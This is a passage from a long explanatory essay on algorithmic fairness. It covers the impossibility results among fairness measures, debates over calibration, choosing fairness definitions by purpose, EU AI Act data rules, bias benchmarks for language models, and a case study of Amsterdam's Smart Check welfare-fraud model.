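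When base rates differ only slightly, it is also possible to come close to equality on all three measures. With base rates of 45% and 40%, a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30%, the false positive rates have to be 38% and 31%. If the office lets PPV differ slightly, at 62% in the first group and 58% in the second, the false positive rates become 35% and 34%. PPV and the false positive rate still differ between the groups, but many people would accept differences of this size.

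Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied how often such compromises exist. They calculated that if each measure may differ by up to 5 points between groups, many models are possible when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. They then searched five real datasets for selections of people in which the false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV were all nearly equal between groups. For 29 of the 32 combinations of outcome and group, at least one selection size worked. One exception was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. In data on travel times in New York, the racial groups' base rates differed by more than 20 points but were closer to 50%, and selecting anywhere from 5% to 55% of people worked.

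Bell and colleagues used the true outcomes to choose these selections, so their experiment proves that nearly fair selections exist, but not that a developer could train a model to find them. The experiment is also consistent with a second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, under which predictions can approximately meet all the requirements only if base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. How close to equal or perfect they must be depends on how much deviation from the requirements is allowed.

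Smola and Smola calculate the minimum unfairness for yes-or-no decisions, measured as the gap in selection rates plus the largest gap in error rates. The minimum is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the share of people with the condition whom the model flags and the share of other people whom it flags. If the tax office's model had a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, the minimum would be (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.3, or 15 points. The model would flag 45% of A and 30% of B, so it would be exactly at the minimum. When Smola and Smola tested several methods of making models fairer on three datasets, most results were well above the minimum, which suggests that developers could often have had a fairer model without making it less useful.

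Another way around the conflict is to apply different requirements to different parts of a system. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026), Reich and Vijaykumar found conditions under which the scores can be calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions based on them have equal error rates.

Penn and Patty question the assumption that base rates are fixed, since penalties may change how people behave. If the tax office raised the fine for understating income in group A, more people there might report honestly, until both groups had the same base rate. Penn and Patty prove that, under mild conditions, an institution could use penalties in this way to equalise both the error rates and the reliability of its flags. But the same offence could then carry a larger fine in one group than in the other. Many people would find this less fair than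 unequal error rates, though Penn and Patty note that some penalties already rise with income.

### Hedden's coins and rooms

When reasonable requirements conflict, one response is to ask whether fairness needs them all. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven statistical criteria and argues that only calibration within groups can be necessary for fairness. He describes an obviously fair prediction and checks which criteria it violates, since a criterion that a perfectly fair prediction violates cannot be necessary.

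Everybody in Hedden's example receives a coin at random, and each coin carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. An algorithm reads each label, gives it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, each room has 10 heads, so the base rates are equal. The other measures are not:

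| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, out of everyone | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% |
| False positive share | 15% | 20% |

The algorithm treats everyone alike and ignores which room they are in, and no other method could be expected to predict better. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to 50/50. Yet it violates ten of Hedden's eleven criteria. The false positive share, which is not on his list, also differs between the rooms. The scores are calibrated, since 75% of the coins labelled 0.75 land heads, and the other labels match their outcomes in the same way.

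Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates alone do not prove unfairness, which undermines an audit that treats them as proof. He accepts that they can still be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can lead to unfair decisions. In that case, he thinks the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm, for example in a different cutoff or a change in the tax system.

### Replies to Hedden

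Some critics doubt that the lesson carries over from coins to people. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), which summarises a reply Hertweck wrote with three colleagues, argues that a coin's label is information about that coin, whereas most machine learning predicts what one person will do from what other people did. It concludes that measures comparing groups may still be relevant for most decisions based on predictions.

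Hedden anticipates part of this objection. He considers a model that predicts real behaviour, such as repaying a loan, and imagines randomly assigning the people it scores to two rooms. The model's error rates could again differ between the rooms without the model being unfair to anyone in either room. But this version also assumes that each person's score is their true probability, which no bank can know. In practice, a higher error rate in one group may mean that the bank's records describe that group badly.

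Real groups also have histories, unlike Hedden's rooms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Grant argues that disadvantaged people often lack the recorded features that predict good outcomes. A reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood may therefore have no way to show it. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably harming its predictions for others. On this view, room B's extra errors would be unfair if past injustice had made its members harder to predict and the developers had failed to make such an improvement.

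Other critics attack calibration itself. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the usual defense, which is that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. Hu objects that each person belongs to many groups. Suppose that 100 women, half of them older and half younger, receive a score of 0.5, and 50 of them have the condition, as the score predicts. If 40 of those 50 are older, the score corresponds to a probability of 80% for older women and 20% for younger ones. Only a perfect model is calibrated for every possible group, because one can always define a group of the people a model gets wrong. Eva answers that we are likely to care only about socially significant groups, such as those defined by race or sex. This narrows the problem, but somebody still has to decide which groups and combinations count.

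Eva also rejects the idea that calibration is enough. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, he argues that fairness also requires base rate tracking, which means that the difference between two groups' average scores must equal the difference between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking is weaker than calibration but still incompatible with equal error rates, except in trivial cases. If a and b are the same in both groups, as in the calculation above, the average scores differ by (a − b) times the difference in base rates. This equals the difference in base rates only if a − b is 1, which again means perfect prediction.

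Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that even calibration is necessary for fairness. He argues that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring is unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If he is right, none of Hedden's eleven criteria is necessary.

### Calibrated discrimination

People can also use a calibrated model to discriminate deliberately. Suppose a lender wants to avoid lending to group B, and 90% of group A live in the north of a city while 90% of B live in the south. In the north, 15% of borrowers in each group default. In the south, 30% do. Half of the southern borrowers in each group have good credit records, and 10% of them default, compared with 50% of the other half. The lender ignores credit records, scores everyone by the default rate in their neighbourhood, and refuses anyone with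 a score above 0.2.

The scores are 0.15 in the north and 0.3 in the south, and both are exactly right for each group, so they are calibrated. The lender accepts 90% of A and 10% of B. It turns away all southerners with good records, although they are safer borrowers than the average northerner. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, a talk on such definitions, Goel concludes that calibration offers "little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

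This example is consistent with Hedden's view that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, which may also require a model to ignore protected attributes and proxies for them. A ban on proxies would rule out this lender's model. But Hedden points out that such a ban can conflict with calibration. If the coins had no labels, and all we knew was that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30%, calibrated scores would have to depend on the room. Hedden would then give up the ban and keep calibration. For the lender, the natural test would be whether better information was available, and it was, in the credit records. An auditor could not learn this from the lender's predictions and their outcomes, and would also have to ask what information the lender left out and why.

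## How purpose and setting decide which definition applies

It is mathematically impossible for a tax office's model to satisfy every definition of fairness, but mathematics alone cannot settle which ones the office should give up. Many researchers think the choice should depend on what the model is for and where people will use it. Each definition protects people from a different wrong, they argue, and which wrong matters most depends on how the decision affects people. For instance, equal false negative rates protect people whose condition a model might miss, while equal false positive rates protect people it might wrongly accuse.

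*Landscape Summary*, a 2019 review by Rovatsos, Mittelstadt and Koene for a British government advisory body, found no general approach to fairness that suits every case. It compares a test for a job with a test required for voting. Both could give everyone the same opportunity, but most people think a job may depend on talent and effort and the right to vote may not. A voting test would be unfair even if it measured talent perfectly in every group.

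Someone could agree with Hedden that only calibration can be necessary for a fair prediction and still accept this argument as a claim about the decisions people base on predictions.

### Screening, lending, hiring and dosing

Suppose a hospital screens for a cancer that is often fatal unless treated early, and doctors can rule it out with a second scan. The false negative rate matters most here, because a missed case may lead to a death, while a false alarm leads to a week of anxiety. If two groups each have 100 people with the cancer, and the screening program misses 10 in one group and 30 in the other, 20 more people go untreated in the second. Equalising the rates by missing 30 in each group would help nobody. Demographic parity would also be a poor goal. If the cancer is twice as common in one group, sending equal shares of both for a second scan would mean missing cases in that group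 or scanning more healthy people in the other. If the follow-up were risky surgery instead of a scan, false positives would matter much more.

A bank can use the same credit score in two ways that call for different definitions of fairness. If it uses the score to set interest rates, calibration matters most. Suppose it makes one-year loans of £1,000 and loses the whole amount when a borrower defaults. To cover its losses on people with a 10% chance of default, it must charge each of them about £111. If only 6% of the people given that score in one group default, £64 would be enough, and each of those borrowers overpays by £47. If the bank instead uses the score to refuse people, the main wrong is to applicants who would have repaid, and it should check whether it refuses the same share of them in each group. Approving too many people also does harm, because a borrower who defaults may lose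 a home.

Error rates are harder to use at the engineering company because its labels are managers' decisions, and any prejudice in those decisions would distort the error rates. Selection rates do not depend on those labels, so they are a useful first check. But Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that the four-fifths guideline is only the first step in US law. An employer that fails it can still show that its selection test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

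The right definition also depends on the stage of the decision. When a program sifts CVs, wrongly rejecting an applicant ends that person's chances, while wrongly passing one only makes a little extra work for the employer. Selbst and colleagues suggest that equal false positive rates might matter most in criminal justice, because false positives keep people locked up.

In medicine, giving everyone the same treatment can be unfair. Women clear the sleeping drug zolpidem from their blood more slowly than men. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended dose for women, because some still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous. A dosing program that satisfied demographic parity by giving men and women the same average dose would repeat the earlier mistake. A better requirement is that equal shares of men and women end up with a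 safe and effective amount in their blood. Sex is only a proxy for how quickly a person clears the drug, so a doctor who could measure that directly would have less reason to consider sex.

In these cases, knowing the purpose helps more with ruling out definitions of fairness than with choosing a single one. People who agree about the purpose may still disagree about whether the differences in their records are real.

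### Two assumptions about recorded differences

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker wants to know about from the facts that get recorded. A college may want students with grit, but it sees only their answers to a questionnaire. An employer may want someone who knows the job, but it sees only years of experience. Since nobody can observe these qualities directly, a designer has to assume something about how the record relates to them.

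One assumption, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the record is accurate enough for the task. Let d be the true difference between two people in the qualities that matter, and let d′ be the recorded difference. The assumption is that

|d − d′| ≤ ε

for every pair of people, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. A designer who accepts it can aim for individual fairness. If a model's decisions about any two people differ by an amount within δ of their recorded difference, they differ by an amount within δ + ε of the true one. A college that trusts its exam can therefore give similar decisions to applicants with similar results, and know that it is treating similar people similarly.

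The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the underlying qualities have almost the same distribution in every group, so any large gap between groups in the record must come from how the record was produced. Under this assumption, Friedler and colleagues prove that giving groups similar outcomes, as demographic parity does, guarantees that the process as a whole does not discriminate between them. They also allow a moral reading of the assumption, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. On this reading, groups may really differ in what they have achieved, but only because of things outside their members' control, such as bad schools, which decision-makers should not hold against them.

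Suppose the average exam score is 60 in group A and 50 in group B. A college that assumes the scores reflect ability accurately will use one cutoff for everybody. A college that assumes the groups are equally able on average, and that the exam understates B's ability, will add ten points to B's scores or admit the same share of each group. If the first college is wrong, it turns away people in B who are as able as those it admits from A. If the second is wrong, it turns away stronger applicants in A for weaker ones in B, which Friedler and colleagues also count as discrimination. Both could be wrong, since a badly designed exam might account for four of the ten points and a real difference in preparation for the other six.

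The two assumptions help sort the other definitions. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) connects calibration with the first one, because calibration lets outcomes differ between groups as much as their recorded base rates do. It also argues that the real conflict is between the assumptions, not between individual and group fairness. Someone who believes that the exam is harder for B could set a target for the group, or count a 50 in B as similar to a 60 in A. Equal error rates also require some trust in the record, because counting a model's errors means treating the recorded outcomes as true.

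Evidence can sometimes show which assumption is correct, but it is often missing. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that true reoffending rates are usually impossible to measure, so a court that uses a model trained on arrests has to assume something about them.

The same record can be accurate for one purpose and misleading for another. An exam may correctly measure what students have learned but be a poor measure of what they could have learned at a better school. Friedler and colleagues describe colleges with different aims. One admits the students who have achieved most so far, another looks for innate potential, and a third wants to even out differences between social classes. The first has most reason to trust the exam, and the third has to treat the classes as equal. Friedler and colleagues borrow the economist John Roemer's idea that such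 disagreements are often about when in a person's life society should stop equalising opportunities and start holding people responsible for their own efforts.

### Moving a fair model somewhere else

If fairness depends on the setting, a model that is fair in one place may be unfair in another. Programmers value reusable code, and many researchers have designed fairness corrections to work with any model and task. Selbst and colleagues use the term "portability trap" for the mistake of assuming that a system designed for one setting will be fair in another. They argue that this can happen even between two courts that use the same kind of risk score.

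Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose a model predicts which defendants will miss a court date. In one city, two ethnic groups miss court dates at the same rate, and the model's error rates and the reliability of its flags are the same for both groups. In a second city, where the groups miss court dates at different rates, the model can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags.

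A developer could detect that change by testing the model on local data, but a change in what a flag means is harder to see in data. If the first city sends flagged defendants a reminder and a bus ticket, a false positive wastes a bus ticket and a false negative leaves someone without help. If the second city jails them, a false positive puts an innocent person in jail for weeks. Selbst and colleagues note that standard methods for adapting a model to a new setting treat the change as purely statistical, which misses most of what is different about the second city.

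The people who use a model can also undo its fairness. Suppose a program recommends jail before trial for 20% of each group. If judges follow every recommendation for one group but overrule half of them for the other, they will jail 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. The program would still meet a definition of fairness that covers only its recommendations.

### Picking a flattering measure

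Critics can object that the argument from purpose lets a company test its model against a dozen definitions, find the two it passes, and then argue that its context calls for those two. The maker of the tax office's model could advertise its equal false negative and false discovery rates without mentioning its unequal false positive rates. When ProPublica criticised COMPAS for unequal error rates, Northpointe replied with a measure on which its product did well. Northpointe may have sincerely believed this was the right measure, but outsiders had no way to tell.

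One remedy is for developers to justify their choice of definition in public before they see the results. A bank could state that wrongly refusing good borrowers is the worst error its model can make, name the measure it will use, and promise to report the other measures too. It could still choose badly, but someone would notice if it changed the measure after a bad result.

Another way to choose a definition is to give the people affected a say. Selbst and colleagues argue that societies continually debate what is fair, and that fixing one version of fairness in code without an open process violates democratic ideals. Rovatsos and colleagues count the chance to influence the rules, and to appeal against a decision, as part of fair procedure. But those affected may want different things. Defendants have most to fear from false positives, while victims of crime have most to fear from false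 negatives, so whoever organises the consultation can influence its outcome by deciding how many of each to invite.

The law can also set minimum standards that apply whatever fairness measure a developer prefers. A US employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law even if the company's statistics look balanced. But these standards leave much undecided, and Rovatsos and colleagues note that British law covers only some forms of algorithmic bias.

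These safeguards would leave developers some room to pick a convenient measure. The objection still does not show that context is irrelevant, and a single compulsory measure would be worse in some settings. Requiring demographic parity everywhere would stop a company from choosing the measure that makes it look best, but it would also mean giving men and women the same average dose of zolpidem.

### Data quality in the EU's AI Act

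European law ties the quality of data to a purpose. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text of the main rule in the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors "in view of the intended purpose". The data must also reflect the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, so a hiring program trained on Finnish CVs might not meet the standard in Portugal. The Act's stated reason for such rules, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, is to make systems work as intended and keep them from becoming a source of illegal discrimination.

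Developers must also state what they assume the data measure and represent. The engineering company, for example, would have to state whether its files represent managers' decisions or applicants' abilities. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs, as in the patrol example, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

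Article 10 does not name a statistical definition of fairness, so it leaves much of that choice to the developer, along with the choice of purpose. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company could therefore lighten its duties by describing a narrow purpose. But the definition also covers uses described in sales materials, so the company could not safely advertise a wider use than it had prepared for.

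*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For stand-alone systems, such as a program that sifts CVs, the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

The amendments also changed who may use sensitive data to look for bias. A developer cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing or estimating people's ethnicity, which European privacy law generally protects. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases. The new provision, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, keeps that permission and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers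 and users of other AI. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports that negotiators restored a condition that the processing must be strictly necessary. The permission takes effect before the duties do, so that developers can start checking for bias early.

### Models without a single purpose

A chatbot may help one person write a job application, explain employment law to another, and answer a third's medical question. If the right definition depends on purpose, the chatbot's developer cannot choose one in advance for every use. Developers usually have the model treat all groups alike by default. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this default is often wrong. Their examples include Google's Gemini, which drew racially diverse Nazis, and Anthropic's Claude, which answered that military fitness requirements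 are the same for men and women.

Researchers reviewed 37 published tests of bias in language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. They then wrote eight tests of their own, with 2,000 questions each. In half the questions the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same.

Four of the tests concern facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. In one question about US law, a clothing shop bans employees from wearing headwear, and the model must choose whether a baseball cap or a hijab is the item the shop could forbid an applicant to wear. The answer is the cap, because employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice. The other four tests concern values. In one, the model must choose whether Black or white Americans, or neither, should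 get extra help to enter an occupation, and the expected answer depends on whether Black Americans are under-represented in it. In another, it must choose who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

Wang and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Let N be the number of questions that call for a distinction, A the number of those on which the model picks the right group, and W the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly picks out a group. Then

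difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

If a model answers 600 of 1,000 distinction questions correctly and wrongly picks out a group in 200 of the other 1,000 questions, it scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75, for contextual awareness. A model that answered every distinction question correctly but also picked out a group in all the others would score 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing gives about 0.33 on both.

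Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on older tests of bias, scoring at least 0.95, but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly stated that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to draw distinctions where they should not.

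The factual tests are good evidence that a model can become less accurate when its developers or users tell it to be fair. The value tests are easier to dispute, because a person who opposes affirmative action would mark many of the answers differently. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the tests whose values they share instead of averaging all eight. Many of the questions are also variations on a small set of cases. The legal test, for instance, uses 66 scenarios for each kind of question. Most of the tests also reflect American or Western norms.

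### Equal treatment as a shortcut

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) offers another explanation for the low scores. It suggests that models can recognise relevant differences, but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier when a single question requires two hard judgements at once, whether a difference matters and what follows from it.

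To test this, Zhang and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether group membership was relevant before answering each question in the four value tests. This two-step method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, even compared with a method that showed the model sample answers from the same test. In all but two combinations, it also did better than giving models the definitions of the two principles.

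Zhang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of seven of the models. In six of them, when the model answered directly, this activity leaned towards equal treatment in more than 70% of the scenarios, which fits the idea that equal treatment is a default.

But a model can raise its difference awareness by drawing more distinctions, including wrong ones. The table gives averages across the ten models for three of the tests. Overall accuracy also counts the equal-treatment questions.

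| What the test asks | Difference awareness, one step | Difference awareness, two steps | Overall accuracy, one step | Overall accuracy, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which assumption about a person is more harmful | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Which phrase is more harmful | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Which group should get more help to enter an occupation | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |

On the first two tests, splitting the question made the models better overall. On the third, accuracy did not change, because gains on one kind of question offset losses on the other. Accuracy on the equal-treatment questions fell from about 53% to 25%. In the first step, eight of the ten models classified group membership as relevant in over 96% of the cases, when it was relevant in only half.

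Zhang and colleagues also replaced the models' first answers with the correct ones, which raised overall accuracy on the third test to about 77%. This suggests the models could often use the information that a difference mattered but were bad at working it out themselves. On the first two tests, even incorrect first answers had little effect on the results, which suggests that the split helps there for some other reason. The study therefore supports the view that models default to equal treatment, but it doesn't show that they can identify when they should stop. An employer who uses a chatbot for one task could supply some of the missing context, such as the figures on who works in an occupation.

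### Neutrality as a rival standard

The US government has chosen a different standard for general-purpose models. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Like Wang and colleagues, the order cites an image generator that changed the race of historical figures, which it attributes to developers putting diversity goals ahead of accuracy. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

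The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued instructions in December 2025 that rely largely on disclosure. Agencies ask vendors for documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and for a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

On questions of fact, the order and the difference-awareness tests mostly agree. A model that denies that only men have to register for the US draft fails both. They differ on questions of value. When the question is who should get more help to enter an occupation where Black Americans are under-represented, Wang and colleagues count "Black Americans" as the right answer. A supporter of the order could call that a political judgement, though "no additional effort is needed" is one too. A neutral model might set out the arguments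 on both sides, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that.

Supporters of the order argue that officials and the public need to be able to trust the answers they get from government software, and that a company should not slip its politics into a tool taxpayers pay for. They can also point out that the order applies only to what the government buys, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else. The disclosure rules are useful under any definition of fairness, because they help users see which judgements a developer has made.

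Critics reply that the order itself is not neutral, because it singles out one set of political ideas. Its description of DEI in AI includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and sometimes find evidence for. The order's two principles could then conflict. A truthful model has to report that hospital software underestimated the needs of Black patients, but a cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the subject. Critics also worry that vague terms give officials power over models' output, and that the effects will reach the public, since companies often sell the government much the same models they sell to everyone else.

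Whether neutrality is a good standard also depends on the task. An agency that uses a chatbot to explain tax forms has good reason to keep political judgements out of the answers, but one that investigates housing discrimination needs a model that can discuss unconscious bias and distinguish a landlord's lawful reason for refusing a tenant from an excuse.

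## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Unlike a chatbot's developer, a city that screens welfare applications makes one kind of decision, so it can choose a definition of fairness that suits its purpose. Amsterdam tried this with Smart Check, a model for spotting applications that might be wrong. The city began designing it in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Dutch government had used an algorithm to profile parents for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them, mostly migrants or migrants' children.

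Outsiders know an unusual amount about Smart Check because the city gave journalists its code and documents. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence of how public-sector systems behave in use. Most of the figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account by Lighthouse Reports, one of the newsrooms involved.

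Before Smart Check, caseworkers read every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified. Anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay it back, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of this debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

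The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation worthy" or not, a judgement that the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The model therefore learned mostly from people whom somebody already suspected.

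### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of those flagged) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of all applicants) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
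| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The last two rows have the same numerator, so dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that did not merit investigation. This is 17.68/43.88, or about 40%, for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70/25.86, or about 53%, for Dutch applicants. Their base rates are therefore about 60% and 47%. The false positive rate was about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants. By Chouldechova's formula, the difference in base rates alone would produce about the same ratio, even if the model's flags were equally reliable for both groups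 and it missed the same share of cases in each.

Both base rates are close to the rate in the training data and far above 7%, so the applications they come from were probably not typical of all applications. The rates also depend on human judgements about which cases should be investigated.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share across groups because it thought the worst harm the model could cause was an investigation without cause, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on efficiency.

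Many researchers recommend this kind of reasoning from purpose, but it does not clearly favour the false positive share over the false positive rate. If the share had been exactly 15% in both groups, with each group's base rate unchanged, 37% of non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have been flagged, compared with 28% of Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. The city's measure suits someone concerned with the burden on a whole community, but a blameless applicant has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

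### Correcting the first model

The city tested the model, Smart Check, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender, but Smart Check used neither.

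The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they replace people with a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern. Selection could explain why a model trained on their cases leaned the other way. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would find nothing, and Dutch applicants would look safer in the records than they were. Kallus and Zhou's hypothetical bank distorted its records in a similar way by lending to weaker applicants from one group only. This explanation would fit the base rates of 47% and 60%, but prejudiced labels could produce the same figures.

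To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that nationality and label were no longer associated. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled worth investigating and to Western applicants labelled not worth investigating. On the test applications, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the model looked fairer than the caseworkers. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than they were.

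But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model was also more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, a bias the city had not looked for, and reweighting by nationality made it worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that even if the model became fair to migrants as a whole, it might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

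### The 2023 pilot

Starting between April and June 2023 (accounts differ), the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased, but the chance that one would find something barely changed. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024.

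The city's own project summary, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to the summary, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The disagreement about performance is hard to resolve because it is unclear what the city compared the pilot with. Lighthouse Reports write that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with, while the Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed the same applications. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Algorithm Register, may explain the difference. An enforcement employee checked every application the model flagged but already knew about the flag, so the check was not an independent screening. Ordinary staff handled the unflagged applications and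 could still refer them for investigation. Anything they overlooked would not appear in the records as a mistake by the model.

### Why the bias may have reversed

The applicants may have changed between the test and the pilot, since the test applications dated from the pandemic and the pilot came more than a year later. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, Weerts (2026) notes that a change in law or policy can make past decisions a poor guide to new ones. The City of Amsterdam's *Part 3* describes how its data scientists had already seen the mix of cases affect results when they worked on a model for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They divided one group's false positive rate by another's, so a ratio of 1 meant equality. When they tested the model on recent cases, which had all begun with a complaint from a member of the public, the ratios differed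 from 1 by 0.40 on average. When they mixed in older cases that had begun in other ways, the average difference fell to 0.16. Removing the cases without complaints from the mixture raised it to 0.31.

The reweighting could also have overcorrected if the applicants had changed, so that the difference between nationalities was smaller in 2023 than in the training data. This would less easily explain the reversal between men and women, since the city did not reweight by sex.

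Differences in how staff judged the flags could also explain the change. A flag counts as wrong only if an employee decides the application did not merit investigation. If the staff who checked flags in the pilot were stricter with men and migrants than those who checked the earlier test, more of the flags on women and Dutch applicants would have counted as mistakes, even if the model had behaved the same way.

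The threshold was almost certainly too low. About half of the cases in the training data merited investigation. Suppose a score of 0.56 was accurate there, which means odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of ordinary applications merit investigation, those odds have to be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. This lowers them to about 0.096 to 1, a probability of roughly 9%. The city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.93 for the least suspicious flagged application to be as likely as not to merit investigation. The low threshold would account for the extra investigations, and the city could have fixed it easily, but Lighthouse Reports doubts that it explains why the bias changed direction.

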